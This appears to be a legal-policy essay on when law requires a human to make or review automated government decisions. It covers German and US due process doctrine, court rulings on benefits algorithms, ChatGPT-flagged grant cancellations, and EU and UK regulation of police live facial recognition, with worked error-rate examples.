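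The case for allowing automated decisions subject to review rests partly on cost and partly on how officials behave when a ban requires them to take part. German law places few restrictions on software that only recommends a decision, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may accept its recommendations uncritically because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A ban may therefore lead officials to sign decisions they have not really made. The same problem arises in France, where a report published by Vie publique, the government's information site, notes that courts and scholars question how much humans contribute to decisions described as "partially automated". Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, argue that even AI systems can satisfy the rule of law if their use meets certain conditions.

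Which approach corrects more errors depends on three quantities. Let *u* be the share of wrongly penalised people who ask for a review, *c* the share of those whose penalties the reviewer corrects, and *h* the share of errors that an official would catch by checking every case beforehand. Review corrects more errors than prior checking only if

*u* × *c* > *h*.

Suppose software issues 10,000 penalties and 500 are wrong. If a fifth of the people wrongly penalised ask for a review and reviewers correct nine out of ten of their penalties, 90 errors are corrected and 410 remain. An official who checks every case and catches 40% of the errors corrects 200, but needs 2,500 hours at 15 minutes per case. A rushed official who catches only 5% corrects 25, fewer than the 90 corrected on review.

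The formula leaves out whether the human decision comes before or after the sanction takes effect. A reviewer can refund a fine but cannot undo an arrest or a week without money for food. Drafters should require a human decision before any sanction that cannot be undone, whether or not the statute grants discretion. Automatic approval of a benefit or permit needs much less protection, because the applicant gets what they asked for. A sensible rule could therefore let software grant applications and require an official to decide refusals and penalties.

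### Removing discretion from a statute

A legislature that wants to automate a decision despite a German-style ban can rewrite the underlying law. Suppose a statute provides that a city "may fine an owner up to €1,000 for letting a flat without good reason and without a permit". The drafter can remove the discretion in four steps:

1. Replace "may" with "must", so that the city no longer chooses whether to act.
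2. Replace "up to €1,000" with a fixed €600, so that it no longer chooses the amount.
3. Replace "without good reason" with facts that a database contains, such as a listing on a rental site and no permit in the register that day.
4. Add a provision that authorises full automation and lays down the safeguards that EU law requires.

The new statute passes the German test, and everyone can predict the fine. But an owner who missed the renewal date because she was in hospital now has to pay. She can still demand a human reviewer, but the reviewer can only confirm that the listing had no permit. The reviewer has the information and time to change the outcome but no longer has the authority, so the involvement is not meaningful. A judge who hears her appeal is in much the same position, unless a higher rule, such as proportionality, allows the court to set the fine aside.

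The drafter can avoid this by moving the discretion instead of deleting it. The fine would remain automatic, but a further clause would provide: "On application, an official must cancel or reduce the fine if paying it would cause hardship or the owner had a reasonable excuse. The city may not collect the fine until the official has decided." Under German law, making this relief a separate decision would be safest, so that the discretion does not attach to the automated fine. The official would then have to read only the cases where an owner applies, and could still stop any of those fines before the owner pays. Owners who do not know about the clause or cannot manage the application would pay the full €600.

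## Claiming a human decision under due process and common law

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. A person who wants a human official to decide their case has to argue from the Constitution's due process clauses, the statute the agency was applying, or the common-law principles that judges use to review officials. The Fifth Amendment's due process clause binds the federal government and the Fourteenth Amendment's binds the states. Neither clause contains the word "human", and the leading cases were decided when every decision-maker was a person.

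### Building the claim

A claimant first has to show that the state is depriving them of life, liberty or property, the interests that the due process clauses protect. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a benefit counts as property if some law entitles the person to it. For example, a statute creates an entitlement if everyone who meets its conditions "shall receive" a payment. If officials may grant or refuse the payment as they see fit, the claimant usually has no property interest in it and so no right to due process. American due process therefore gives people the least protection in discretionary decisions, which German law forbids agencies to fully automate.

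The claimant can then ask for notice, a hearing and a neutral decision-maker. All three come from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which New York welfare recipients objected that the city stopped their aid first and heard them afterwards. The city already let recipients protest in writing before the cut, and a senior official reviewed each case. The justices held that this was not enough. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires these safeguards before welfare payments stop:

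- The agency gives timely notice that sets out its reasons.
- The recipient can present evidence and arguments orally, confront hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer.
- The decision-maker is impartial. An official who already knows the case may qualify, but not one who took part in the decision under review.
- The decision-maker states the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it.

A claimant can argue that only a person can hold the hearing *Goldberg* requires. But *Goldberg* does not stop an agency from letting software propose a cut in benefits. Recipients who ask for a hearing get a chance to persuade an official before they lose the money, which amounts to a human veto that the recipient has to request.

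### The Mathews balance

Six years later the Supreme Court made that protection much harder to obtain. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctors and concluded that he was no longer disabled. He could reply in writing but could get an oral hearing only after the payments stopped.

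The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) held that this was enough. Courts must weigh three factors:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure takes it away wrongly, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

The justices distinguished *Goldberg* on the first two factors. Welfare recipients were by definition poor, whereas disability benefits did not depend on need. Disability decisions also rested mainly on medical reports, so a claimant gained less from speaking in person.

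Judges weigh these factors qualitatively, but a hypothetical example with numbers shows how they interact. Suppose a state's software ends $1,000 monthly payments to 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. An uncorrected error lasts a year, until the next assessment, and costs the person $12,000. The state could choose among three procedures.

With *no review*, all 1,000 errors stand.

With *review before the cut*, an official checks every file at $100 per file and catches 600 errors. The checks take a month, during which the state pays $9 million to the 9,000 people who are no longer entitled. The Court in *Mathews* counted such payments as a burden on the government.

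With *review after the cut*, 400 of the people wrongly cut off and 600 of those rightly cut off ask for a hearing. Each hearing costs $300. Officials correct 300 errors after four months and repay the money.

| | No review | Review before the cut | Review after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left standing | 1,000 | 400 | 700 |
| Money wrongly withheld (*L*) | $12.0 million | $4.8 million | $9.6 million |
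| Cost to the state (*C*) | $0 | $10.0 million | $0.3 million |
| Total if *w* = 1 | $12.0 million | $14.8 million | $9.9 million |
| Total if *w* = 3 | $36.0 million | $24.4 million | $29.1 million |

The $9.6 million includes $1.2 million that the state repays, because people went without it when they needed it. The totals are

*w* × *L* + *C*,

where *w* is the weight of a dollar withheld from a claimant compared with a dollar spent by the state. If the two count equally, review after the cut is best. If a lost dollar counts more than about twice as much, because the person has no savings and the rent is due, review before the cut is best. *Goldberg* and *Mathews* can both be right on this view, because *w* is higher for someone on welfare.

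In this example, the month's delay accounts for nine-tenths of the cost of prior review. If officials check the files before the cuts are due, the cost falls to $1 million, and prior review is the better option even at *w* = 1. A claimant should therefore ask the court for a check that fits into the agency's existing timetable.

The balance also shifts against the claimant as software improves. If the software makes 100 errors instead of 1,000 and the other proportions stay the same, a lost dollar has to count about 22 times as much before prior review is worthwhile. The three factors set no minimum level of human involvement.

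### Who has to decide

Some claimants instead allege that the official who signed the decision did not make it. Their precedent is *Morgan v. United States* (1936), in which the Supreme Court decided fifty lawsuits together. Agents who sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards challenged an order by the Secretary of Agriculture that capped their fees. They alleged that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence or the arguments.

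In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that market agents challenging an order of the Secretary of Agriculture had a right to prove that he had not considered the evidence. The statute required a "full hearing", and Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". By this he meant that the official who decides must consider the evidence, though an examiner may take it and assistants may analyse it. The Court also held that the Secretary's own account of his procedure was not conclusive. By the same reasoning, a clerk's standard sentence that "I have reviewed this file" should not settle whether the clerk did.

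The agents won in 1938, when the U.S. Supreme Court declared the order void in *Morgan v. United States*. By then it was clear that the Secretary had read only parts of a transcript of thousands of pages. He had largely adopted findings drafted by the officials who had argued the case against the agents, and the agents had no chance to answer those findings.

When the dispute returned in 1941, the same court said that the trial judge should never have let lawyers question the Secretary about how he had reached his decision. Courts have since usually refused to examine an official's thinking without a strong showing of bad faith, which makes the rule in *Morgan* hard to enforce. Software may make enforcement somewhat easier. A log showing that an official approved 300 cases in ten minutes is evidence about conduct, and a court can read it without questioning anyone about their thoughts.

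A 2026 ruling shows the effect such evidence can have. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had asked ChatGPT whether each project related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. Their prompt, which the law firm Sidley quotes in part, limited each answer to under 120 characters. The staff members pasted the answers into a spreadsheet and presented it to the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald.

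In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), a federal district court in New York describes how nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the reasons for flagging projects. He asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated reason showed no connection to diversity, but its staff refused. He wrote to them that "it's your decision", and they typed his signature on the notices. One stated reason was that a project to digitise historical flap books promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald later agreed that this mischaracterised the grant.

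The judge concluded that DOGE, not McDonald, had made the decision, and that no statute gave DOGE any power over the grants. She also found violations of free speech and equal protection, and rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. She did not rule that a human had to decide. Two people had chosen the method and imposed the result, but Congress had put someone else in charge. The claimants needed the government's files to prove who had decided. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, and about 3,700 more after the judge ordered it to complete the record.

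### Arrests and warrants

The Constitution comes closest to requiring a human decision-maker when police detain someone. The Fourth Amendment requires *probable cause*, a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed a crime. In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the Supreme Court considered a Florida system that let prosecutors charge people and keep them in jail without a judge reviewing the evidence. The Court held that police may arrest someone on their own assessment of probable cause, but that a neutral magistrate must promptly confirm it before any extended detention. In 1991 it set a general limit of 48 hours for this confirmation. The magistrate can decide from written evidence, without the suspect present.

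The magistrate need not be a judge. A Florida man arrested for impaired driving objected that a municipal court clerk with no legal training had issued the warrant. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa*, Powell (1972) wrote for a unanimous court that whoever issues a warrant must be neutral and detached, and capable of determining probable cause. The clerk met both requirements. He worked under the municipal judges, had no ties to the police, and dealt only with breaches of city ordinances. Powell added that a judge with a crowded docket might give applications "more brisk and summary treatment" than a clerk would.

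Software would face considerable obstacles in passing the same tests, although a defender could argue that *Shadwick* concerns function rather than title and that a program might be more consistent than a tired clerk. Powell described magistrates as "public civil officers" and expressly left open whether a state could give the power to issue warrants to anyone outside the judicial branch. Neutrality also requires separation from law enforcement, so a program would struggle to qualify if the police chose its settings. In *Connally v. Georgia* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected warrants from a justice of the peace who earned a fee for each one he issued and nothing for those he refused. A vendor that charged per warrant issued would have the same incentive to approve them.

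*Shadwick* offers a limited guarantee because it settles who may issue warrants but not how carefully they must review them. The court presumed the clerk was competent from the nature of his job and did not ask whether this particular warrant rested on enough evidence. A defendant who thinks a magistrate simply approved a computer's output must challenge that separately.

### What courts have required of algorithms

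Most American disputes about automated decisions have concerned benefits, jobs and criminal sentences. Claimants won several, but usually obtained something other than a human decision.

Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, sharply cut the support budgets of adults with developmental disabilities and refused to disclose the formula. The state said the reasons for the cuts were trade secrets, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented the adults. A federal judge, Lynn Winmill, stopped the cuts and ordered the state to publish the formula. According to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the appeal court's view was that a notice must give the reasons for the intended action. The state's notices listed several factors that might have affected a budget, but Winmill objected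 that they did not say which ones "actually affected each participant's budget" (quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*).

In 2016 he went further and found the formula itself unreliable. He held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* reports, and he ordered additional safeguards. A better formula with clear individual notices could have met his objections.

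Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' assessments to determine how much home care disabled people needed. According to The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026), the algorithm reduced an amputee's care because the patient had no "foot problems". The claimants in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) alleged that their hours fell by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of the decision. The state supreme court upheld a temporary order against the cuts.

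The final ruling was based on how the state had made its rule. In May 2018 a trial judge barred the algorithm until the department properly adopted it, with adequate public notice. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the department proposed an emergency rule and a legislative committee approved it later the same week. The judge blocked that rule too and held the department in contempt. Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) explains that the supreme court disagreed and found that the department had validly made the emergency rule, although the rule used the same method. A claimant who wins because a rule was improperly made may only delay the algorithm until the state passes a new rule.

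Houston's school district evaluated teachers partly by "value-added" scores, which a private company calculated from pupils' test results with secret software. Teachers could lose their jobs over a low score but could not check it. The district would not correct an individual score because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which could change every other teacher's score. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge let the due process claim go to trial. He said the company could keep its secrets, but the district might then have to stop using the scores for decisions about teachers' jobs. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that the teachers could not independently verify.

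**Wisconsin.** Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence after the judge saw his score from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis could not examine how the software weighted the factors. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state supreme court upheld the sentence but limited the use of such scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the determining factor. They must explain the other factors that support the sentence. Each report must also warn judges of the software's limitations, including that it estimates risk from groups of offenders rather than the individual. Of these rulings, *Loomis* comes closest to a human-decision rule. But it leaves enforcement largely to the judge who has seen the score, and a judge strongly influenced by it can still list independent reasons.

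| Case | Did the court require a human decision? | What it required instead, or as well |
|---|---|---|
| *K.W. v. Armstrong* | No | A published formula, individual reasons and a more reliable method |
| *Ledgerwood* | No | A rule made by the proper procedure |
| *Houston Federation of Teachers* | No | A way for teachers to check their scores, or an end to dismissals based on them |
| *Loomis* | Yes, in that the score may not determine the sentence | Written warnings and independent reasons |
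| *American Council of Learned Societies* | No, but the official named by Congress had to make it | Lawful, non-discriminatory criteria |

Claimants have made related arguments against Michigan's automated fraud findings and against fines from traffic cameras.

Federal agencies must also comply with the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts set aside "arbitrary and capricious" decisions. A challenge under the Act does not depend on a protected interest, but it too is mainly a demand for reasons. An agency must not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. Arvind Salem argues in The Regulatory Review that an agency using an opaque model cannot know whether it has done so. Asking the model does not solve this, because the explanation it generates may not give the real reasons for its output.

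### Australia: whether a decision needs a mental process

An Australian tax case raised the more basic question of whether a computer-generated letter was a decision at all. In December 2014 the tax office sent Nicholas Pintarich a letter offering to accept about A$839,000 by the end of January as full payment of his debt, including interest. He borrowed money and paid. The office later said it had never agreed to waive the rest of the interest. An official had entered some details into a template system, which produced the letter, but had not meant to grant a waiver.

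In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court held by two judges to one that the tax office had sent a letter without making a decision. The majority reasoned that a decision requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly, and that the letter was only the outward expression. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with agencies' increasing use of automated systems, and that it would be unfair to let an agency disown a letter that any reader would take to be its decision.

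Here the requirement of a human mind protected the agency rather than the individual. It could also create a problem for someone who receives an automated demand, because an important Australian statute on judicial review applies to "decisions", and if nobody made one, the person may have to use another route to court. Some Australian statutes avoid this problem by treating a computer's output as the responsible official's decision, much as Britain's Social Security Act 1998 does. A drafter who requires a human decision should therefore add that the agency remains bound by what it sends out, whether or not a person considered it.

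### Whether the Constitution requires a person

Legal scholars disagree about what due process should mean for automated agencies. Danielle Citron set out the early case for stronger protection in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She argued that software can change the law without a vote when programmers mistranslate policy into code. Colorado's benefits system, for example, contained more than 900 incorrect rules. Citron wanted agencies to keep audit trails of the rules the software applied, test systems before using them, and avoid automating decisions that need discretion. She also argued that officials who hear appeals should have to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer, to guard against automation bias.

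She also thought that the *Mathews* balance undervalues claims about software. Paying an expert $50,000 to examine the code looks absurd beside one person's $1,000 claim, but it costs only $5 a person if the same code has decided 10,000 cases. A court that weighs only the case before it will miss this.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq considers the usual justifications for a human decision, including accuracy and the chance to be heard, and finds that none supports a general right to one. He points out that people are also biased and opaque, and that adding a human reviewer may worsen the results. He proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would require the state to show that its software is accurate and fair across groups.

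Cary Coglianese and David Lehr reach a similar conclusion from existing doctrine in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). If an algorithm makes fewer errors than officials and costs less, the second and third *Mathews* factors favour it. They also answer the objection that Congress gives power to officials, not machines. An algorithm pursues a goal that officials have specified mathematically, so in their view it has less freedom to make policy than a human subordinate.

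These positions overlap more than the titles suggest. Citron's remedies mostly concern testing and records, which Huq's right would also require. The dispute is over what a hearing is for. If its purpose is to avoid mistakes, Huq, Coglianese and Lehr have the better argument wherever an agency can prove that its software is more accurate, and *Mathews* largely supports them. But accuracy cannot settle the matter if people are also owed an answer from somebody who has listened to them. *Goldberg* offers some support for that view because it required that people be able to speak to the decision-maker in person.

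Salem gives another reason to prefer human decision-makers. Courts have never been able to see officials' real motives either, so they police the procedure instead. But officials swear an oath, have civil service and whistleblower protection when they speak candidly, and leave records that the public can request. None of these checks applies to what a model generates, and an agency can choose not to use one. The argument depends on how well the institutions behind these checks work. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) blame decades of denying agencies legal flexibility and technical resources for a crisis that now drives hasty attempts to replace civil servants with AI.

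Neither side in this debate gives much weight to the possibility that an official might refuse to enforce a harsh rule. A claimant can hardly raise that possibility under *Mathews*, because only wrong decisions count under that test.

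## Authorising live facial recognition in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a *watchlist*, a set of images of people the police are looking for. The software converts each face into a set of numbers, scores its similarity to every image on the list, and alerts officers if a score exceeds a preset threshold. EU law calls the technique *real-time remote biometric identification*. A rule can require a human decision at two points, before the police scan a crowd and before they act on an alert.

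The EU regulates police use of live facial recognition through its 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act. Britain has no statute specifically on the technology, so police forces there work largely from their own policies.

### From plan to arrest under Article 5

Article 5 of the AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces unless they meet several conditions. The ban has been in force since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Police in an EU city would have to meet these conditions if, for example, they believed that a man wanted for armed robbery would pass through the main railway station that weekend and wanted to put live facial recognition cameras at the entrances.

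Police in the European Union first need a permitted aim to use live facial recognition. SAIG's *Artikel 5 verboden AI praktijken*, an unofficial summary of the AI Act, lists three: searching for victims of serious crimes or missing persons, preventing a specific and serious threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects of offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. These offences must also appear in Annex II of the Act, which includes murder, rape and armed robbery. Police therefore cannot use the system to find a shoplifter, even in a country where theft carries four years, because theft is not in the annex. They may use it only to confirm the identity of the person they are targeting, so they cannot put people on the watchlist for owing fines.

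The police also need a national law, because Article 5 does not authorise any force to use live facial recognition. A member state may allow all three aims, some of them or none, and may set stricter conditions. Until it passes a law, its police may not use the technology at all. The German state of Hesse changed its police law in December 2024, and its police began using live facial recognition around Frankfurt's main station in 2025.

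The definition of "real-time" matters in Hungary, where parliament in March 2025 let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, a change aimed at Pride marches. Attending a banned march is a minor offence outside Annex II, so the police could not lawfully scan marchers live. They might argue that they search only recordings, but under the Commission's February 2025 guidelines, a search stops being live only after a significant delay, which means at least that the person has probably left the place. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are non-binding, and the CJEU has final authority over how the law is interpreted.

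Before asking for permission, the police must assess how the deployment would affect fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In an urgent case they may register later, but Article 5 has no such exception for the assessment.

They then send a reasoned request to a judge or an independent administrative authority, whose decision binds them. Article 5, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires this authorisation for "each use". The judge must be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the deployment is necessary and proportionate, and must limit its duration, area and targets to what is strictly necessary. For the robber, the judge might allow only one man's photographs, at two entrances, for two days. This gives a human the power to veto the deployment before the cameras scan anyone.

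If the police receive a tip on Friday evening, they may start live facial recognition immediately, provided the urgency is justified and they request authorisation within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. However, Article 5 of the EU AI Act sets no deadline for the judge's decision, so the scanning could continue through the weekend if no judge is on duty. It also has no rule on what happens to someone the police have already arrested. National law should therefore set a deadline for the decision and require the scanning to stop automatically if that deadline passes.

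Once the software flags a face, the police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output. As with airline passenger records, national law cannot waive this rule. An arrest clearly has such effects, whereas a brief request for identity papers might not. An officer can satisfy the rule by checking the person's documents, but it does not specify how much checking is enough.

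Article 14(5) of the AI Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. The EU has postponed this duty until December 2027, and EU or national law may exempt police, migration and border authorities, whose officials can detain people, if it considers the check disproportionate. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one in five false alerts and they err independently, both will confirm only one in 25. But two officers comparing the same pair of photographs will often make the same mistake, which makes the second check less useful.

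The police must also report each use to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act, and to the data protection authority. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 5 at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and describes enforcement as highly fragmented. The turnover measure has little relevance to a police force, and the Act lets each member state decide whether and to what extent its authorities can fine public bodies.

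### Recordings, borders and national security

Searches of recorded footage come under Article 26(10), which the EU has also postponed until December 2027. If police search recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must request authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours. The administrative authority need not be independent, but its decision must be binding and open to review by a court. Police do not need authorisation to initially identify a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence.

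If a shop's camera films a robbery, police can compare the robber's face with their custody photographs without authorisation. They need authorisation if they then search a month of the city's recordings to find out where he has been. The exemption covers the step at which the software is most likely to bring a stranger into the investigation, because officers at that point know nothing about the person except the resemblance. The article does forbid adverse decisions based solely on the result, and searches with no link to a crime, a threatened crime or a missing person.

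The AI Act's preamble counts airports as "publicly accessible spaces" but excludes border control areas. Article 5's restrictions on live facial recognition therefore apply when police scan a departures hall, but not when officers scan the queue at passport control. Other EU laws govern border checks, and systems used there may still count as high-risk.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A police unit could rely on this exclusion for a counter-terrorism operation, but would lose it by using the same cameras to catch robbers. The word "exclusively" matters most where one agency does both national security work and ordinary policing, and an outside regulator will find exclusive use hard to check.

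Bundesnetzagentur explains that the ban on live facial recognition by police rests on the EU's power to legislate on data protection, while most of Article 5 rests on its power over the internal market. Under protocols to the EU treaties, Denmark is not bound by rules made under the data protection power when they concern police work, and Ireland is bound only in part.

### How many of the people flagged are innocent

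In 2023 London's Metropolitan Police had the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, test its facial recognition software. According to the High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the software wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist held 10,000 people, and one in 60,000 when it held 1,000. Both figures work out at one false match in 60 million comparisons.

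Let *N* be the number of people who pass the camera, *L* the number on the watchlist, *m* the false match rate per comparison, *K* the number of listed people who pass, and *d* the share of them whom the software recognises. Then, to a close approximation,

false alerts = *N* × *L* × *m*,

correct alerts = *K* × *d*.

Suppose 100,000 people walk past, and the software recognises 90% of the listed people among them.

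| People on the watchlist | Listed people who pass | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of those flagged who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 18 | 16.7 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1.8 | 16.7 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 18 | 1.7 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 48% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

"Innocent" here means that the person is not the one on the list. For a given crowd, the proportion of listed people who are present determines the share of false alerts, however long the list is. A list of 10,000 with 20 people present gives the same share as a list of 1,000 with two present, because both have one listed person in 500 present. Shortening a list at random therefore does not help. To reduce the share of false alerts, police have to list people whom they have reason to expect at that place, as in the search for one robber at one station.

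The Met's results on the street were better than the table suggests. Between January and early September 2024, it recorded one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of its alerts were false. That works out to one alert for about every 700 faces, so listed people were common among those passing. The Met had raised its similarity threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 by late July. From 11 September to the end of the year, none of its 453 alerts was false. A higher threshold also means that more wanted people pass unnoticed, and the Met cannot tell from a deployment how many.

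From January to 10 October 2025 there were 12 false alerts. Police did not approach the person in four of these cases, but the other eight people had some contact with the police. Twelve cases are too few to measure how well officers judge alerts. Researchers examined this question more closely in an earlier London trial.

The formula also treats every passer-by as equally likely to match. But someone who looks like a person on the list, such as a close relative, may set off an alert every time they pass, and two officers may make the same mistake as the software.

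### Bridges and the Metropolitan Police policy

In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition breached the right to private life. The European Convention on Human Rights allows the state to restrict this right only "in accordance with the law", and the force's rules left individual officers too much choice about whom to look for and where. Its watchlists could include "other persons where intelligence is required", and none of its documents set criteria for choosing locations. The judges also found that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias.

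In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal accepted that a sufficiently precise published policy could meet the legal standard, and did not rule that the police needed a statute or a judge's permission. It regarded the automatic and almost immediate deletion of the data of anyone who does not match as a crucial safeguard. It also considered the effect on a passer-by whom the police do not stop to be negligible, and held that scanning many other people did not make that effect weightier.

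The Met began full operational use of live facial recognition in January 2020. On 23 February 2024 its software flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge. The man on the watchlist was his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly causing Thompson grievous bodily harm. Officers reviewed the alert and doubted that they had the right man, but still questioned Thompson and made him prove his identity, which he did with a photograph of his passport on his phone. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

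Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued the Met, which reviewed its policy, replaced it in September 2024 and later paid Thompson a settlement. Under the new policy, police may use live facial recognition at hotspots for crime or missing persons, at places where specific intelligence suggests someone on the watchlist will be, or to protect infrastructure or public events.

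An officer applies in writing, and an authorising officer must refuse if the deployment would be disproportionate or if less intrusive means would work. A tactical commander has "absolute discretion" to suspend or end the operation. Specially trained engagement officers assess each alert. Under the policy, an alert must not automatically lead to a stop, but officers are generally expected to engage with the person. Officers should not treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention. If someone does not cooperate, an officer who honestly believes it necessary may detain them first and check afterwards.

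The claimants argued that the new policy still left officers too free to choose locations. A crime hotspot is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for that part of London. A quarter of areas qualify on crime rate alone, however little crime there is, and others may qualify because crime there is rising quickly. Police can also use access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot. The Met maps hotspots as hexagons 400 metres across, and adding a 300-metre margin makes the area about seven times as large.

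On 21 April 2026 Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim. They found that the limits on purpose, watchlists and places worked together, and that the chain of command was "a far cry from the whim, caprice, malice or predilection of an individual officer". The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) adds that "operational experience", one of the grounds for identifying a hotspot, means the force's collective, evidence-based experience, not an officer's hunch.

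The Met won a narrow case. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and they brought no separate claim under equality law. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) notes that this framing left significant questions unanswered. A policy can be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions and still allow more scanning than its benefits justify. Thompson has said that he will seek to appeal.

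The main difference from the EU is who holds the power to refuse.

| Stage | EU, under Article 5 | London, under the Met's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing the technology at all | The national parliament, by not passing a law | The Met's leadership, unless Parliament intervenes |
| Approving a deployment | A judge or independent authority | A Met authorising officer |
| Stopping it midway | The judge, by rejecting an urgent request; the police | The Met's tactical commander |
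| Acting on an alert | The officers who check it | The Met's engagement officers |
| Challenging it afterwards | Regulators and courts | Regulators and courts |

The Met's officers can refuse a deployment at more points than Article 5 specifies, and they know the operation better than a judge would. But until the last stage, everyone who can refuse works for the force that wants the deployment. The policy also covers only overt, live use, so its safeguards do not apply to covert operations or searches of recorded images.

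### More cameras before a British statute

The Met arrested 962 people using live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, and the government keeps no central record of the resulting arrests or convictions. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that the Met has since claimed more than 3,000 arrests in two years. The number of faces scanned in 2025 is uncertain, with the Met reporting over 3 million and Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over* giving 4.2 million.

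The Met has also moved from vans to cameras on street furniture such as lampposts. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the West End and Soho will get the cameras next. The government considers the pilot a considerable success, citing a 10.5% fall in crime in the area from the previous year. Without a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras, it is unclear how much of the fall the cameras caused.

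The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their restrictions. The software may have identified all 86 correctly, in which case a false alert rate would not reflect the burden on the 79 who were stopped but not arrested for such a breach. Some people will think the risk justified those stops, and others will object that the state should not stop people who are obeying the conditions it set. Testing the software's accuracy cannot settle that disagreement.

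The law promised in the same announcement, of 4 November 2026, would require police use to be intelligence-led and proportionate. Police could use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be present. An independent watchdog would advise on standards and could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. A statutory code of practice would contain more detailed standards, and software would have to pass independent tests for bias.

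"Could be present" is a weak test. In a city with thousands of wanted people, some could be almost anywhere, and in the example above nearly half the alerts were false when one person in 500 was on the list. A drafter could require officers to name the people they expect and explain why they expect them there. The announced safeguards also do not require a judge to approve each deployment in advance or an officer to decide on each alert. The announcement mentions a human decision only in a supporting quotation from a former head of counter-terrorism policing.

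Several of those involved agree that Britain needs a statute but disagree about what it should do. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation's *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) accepts that current law gives neither the police nor the public enough confidence. Clarke's *Pair lose High Court challenge against Met use of Live Facial Recognition* reports a warning from the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, that "clumsy regulations" could stifle the technology at an early stage. Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice offer little legal accountability when police breach them, and wants the expansion to stop until safeguards are in place. The government plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50.

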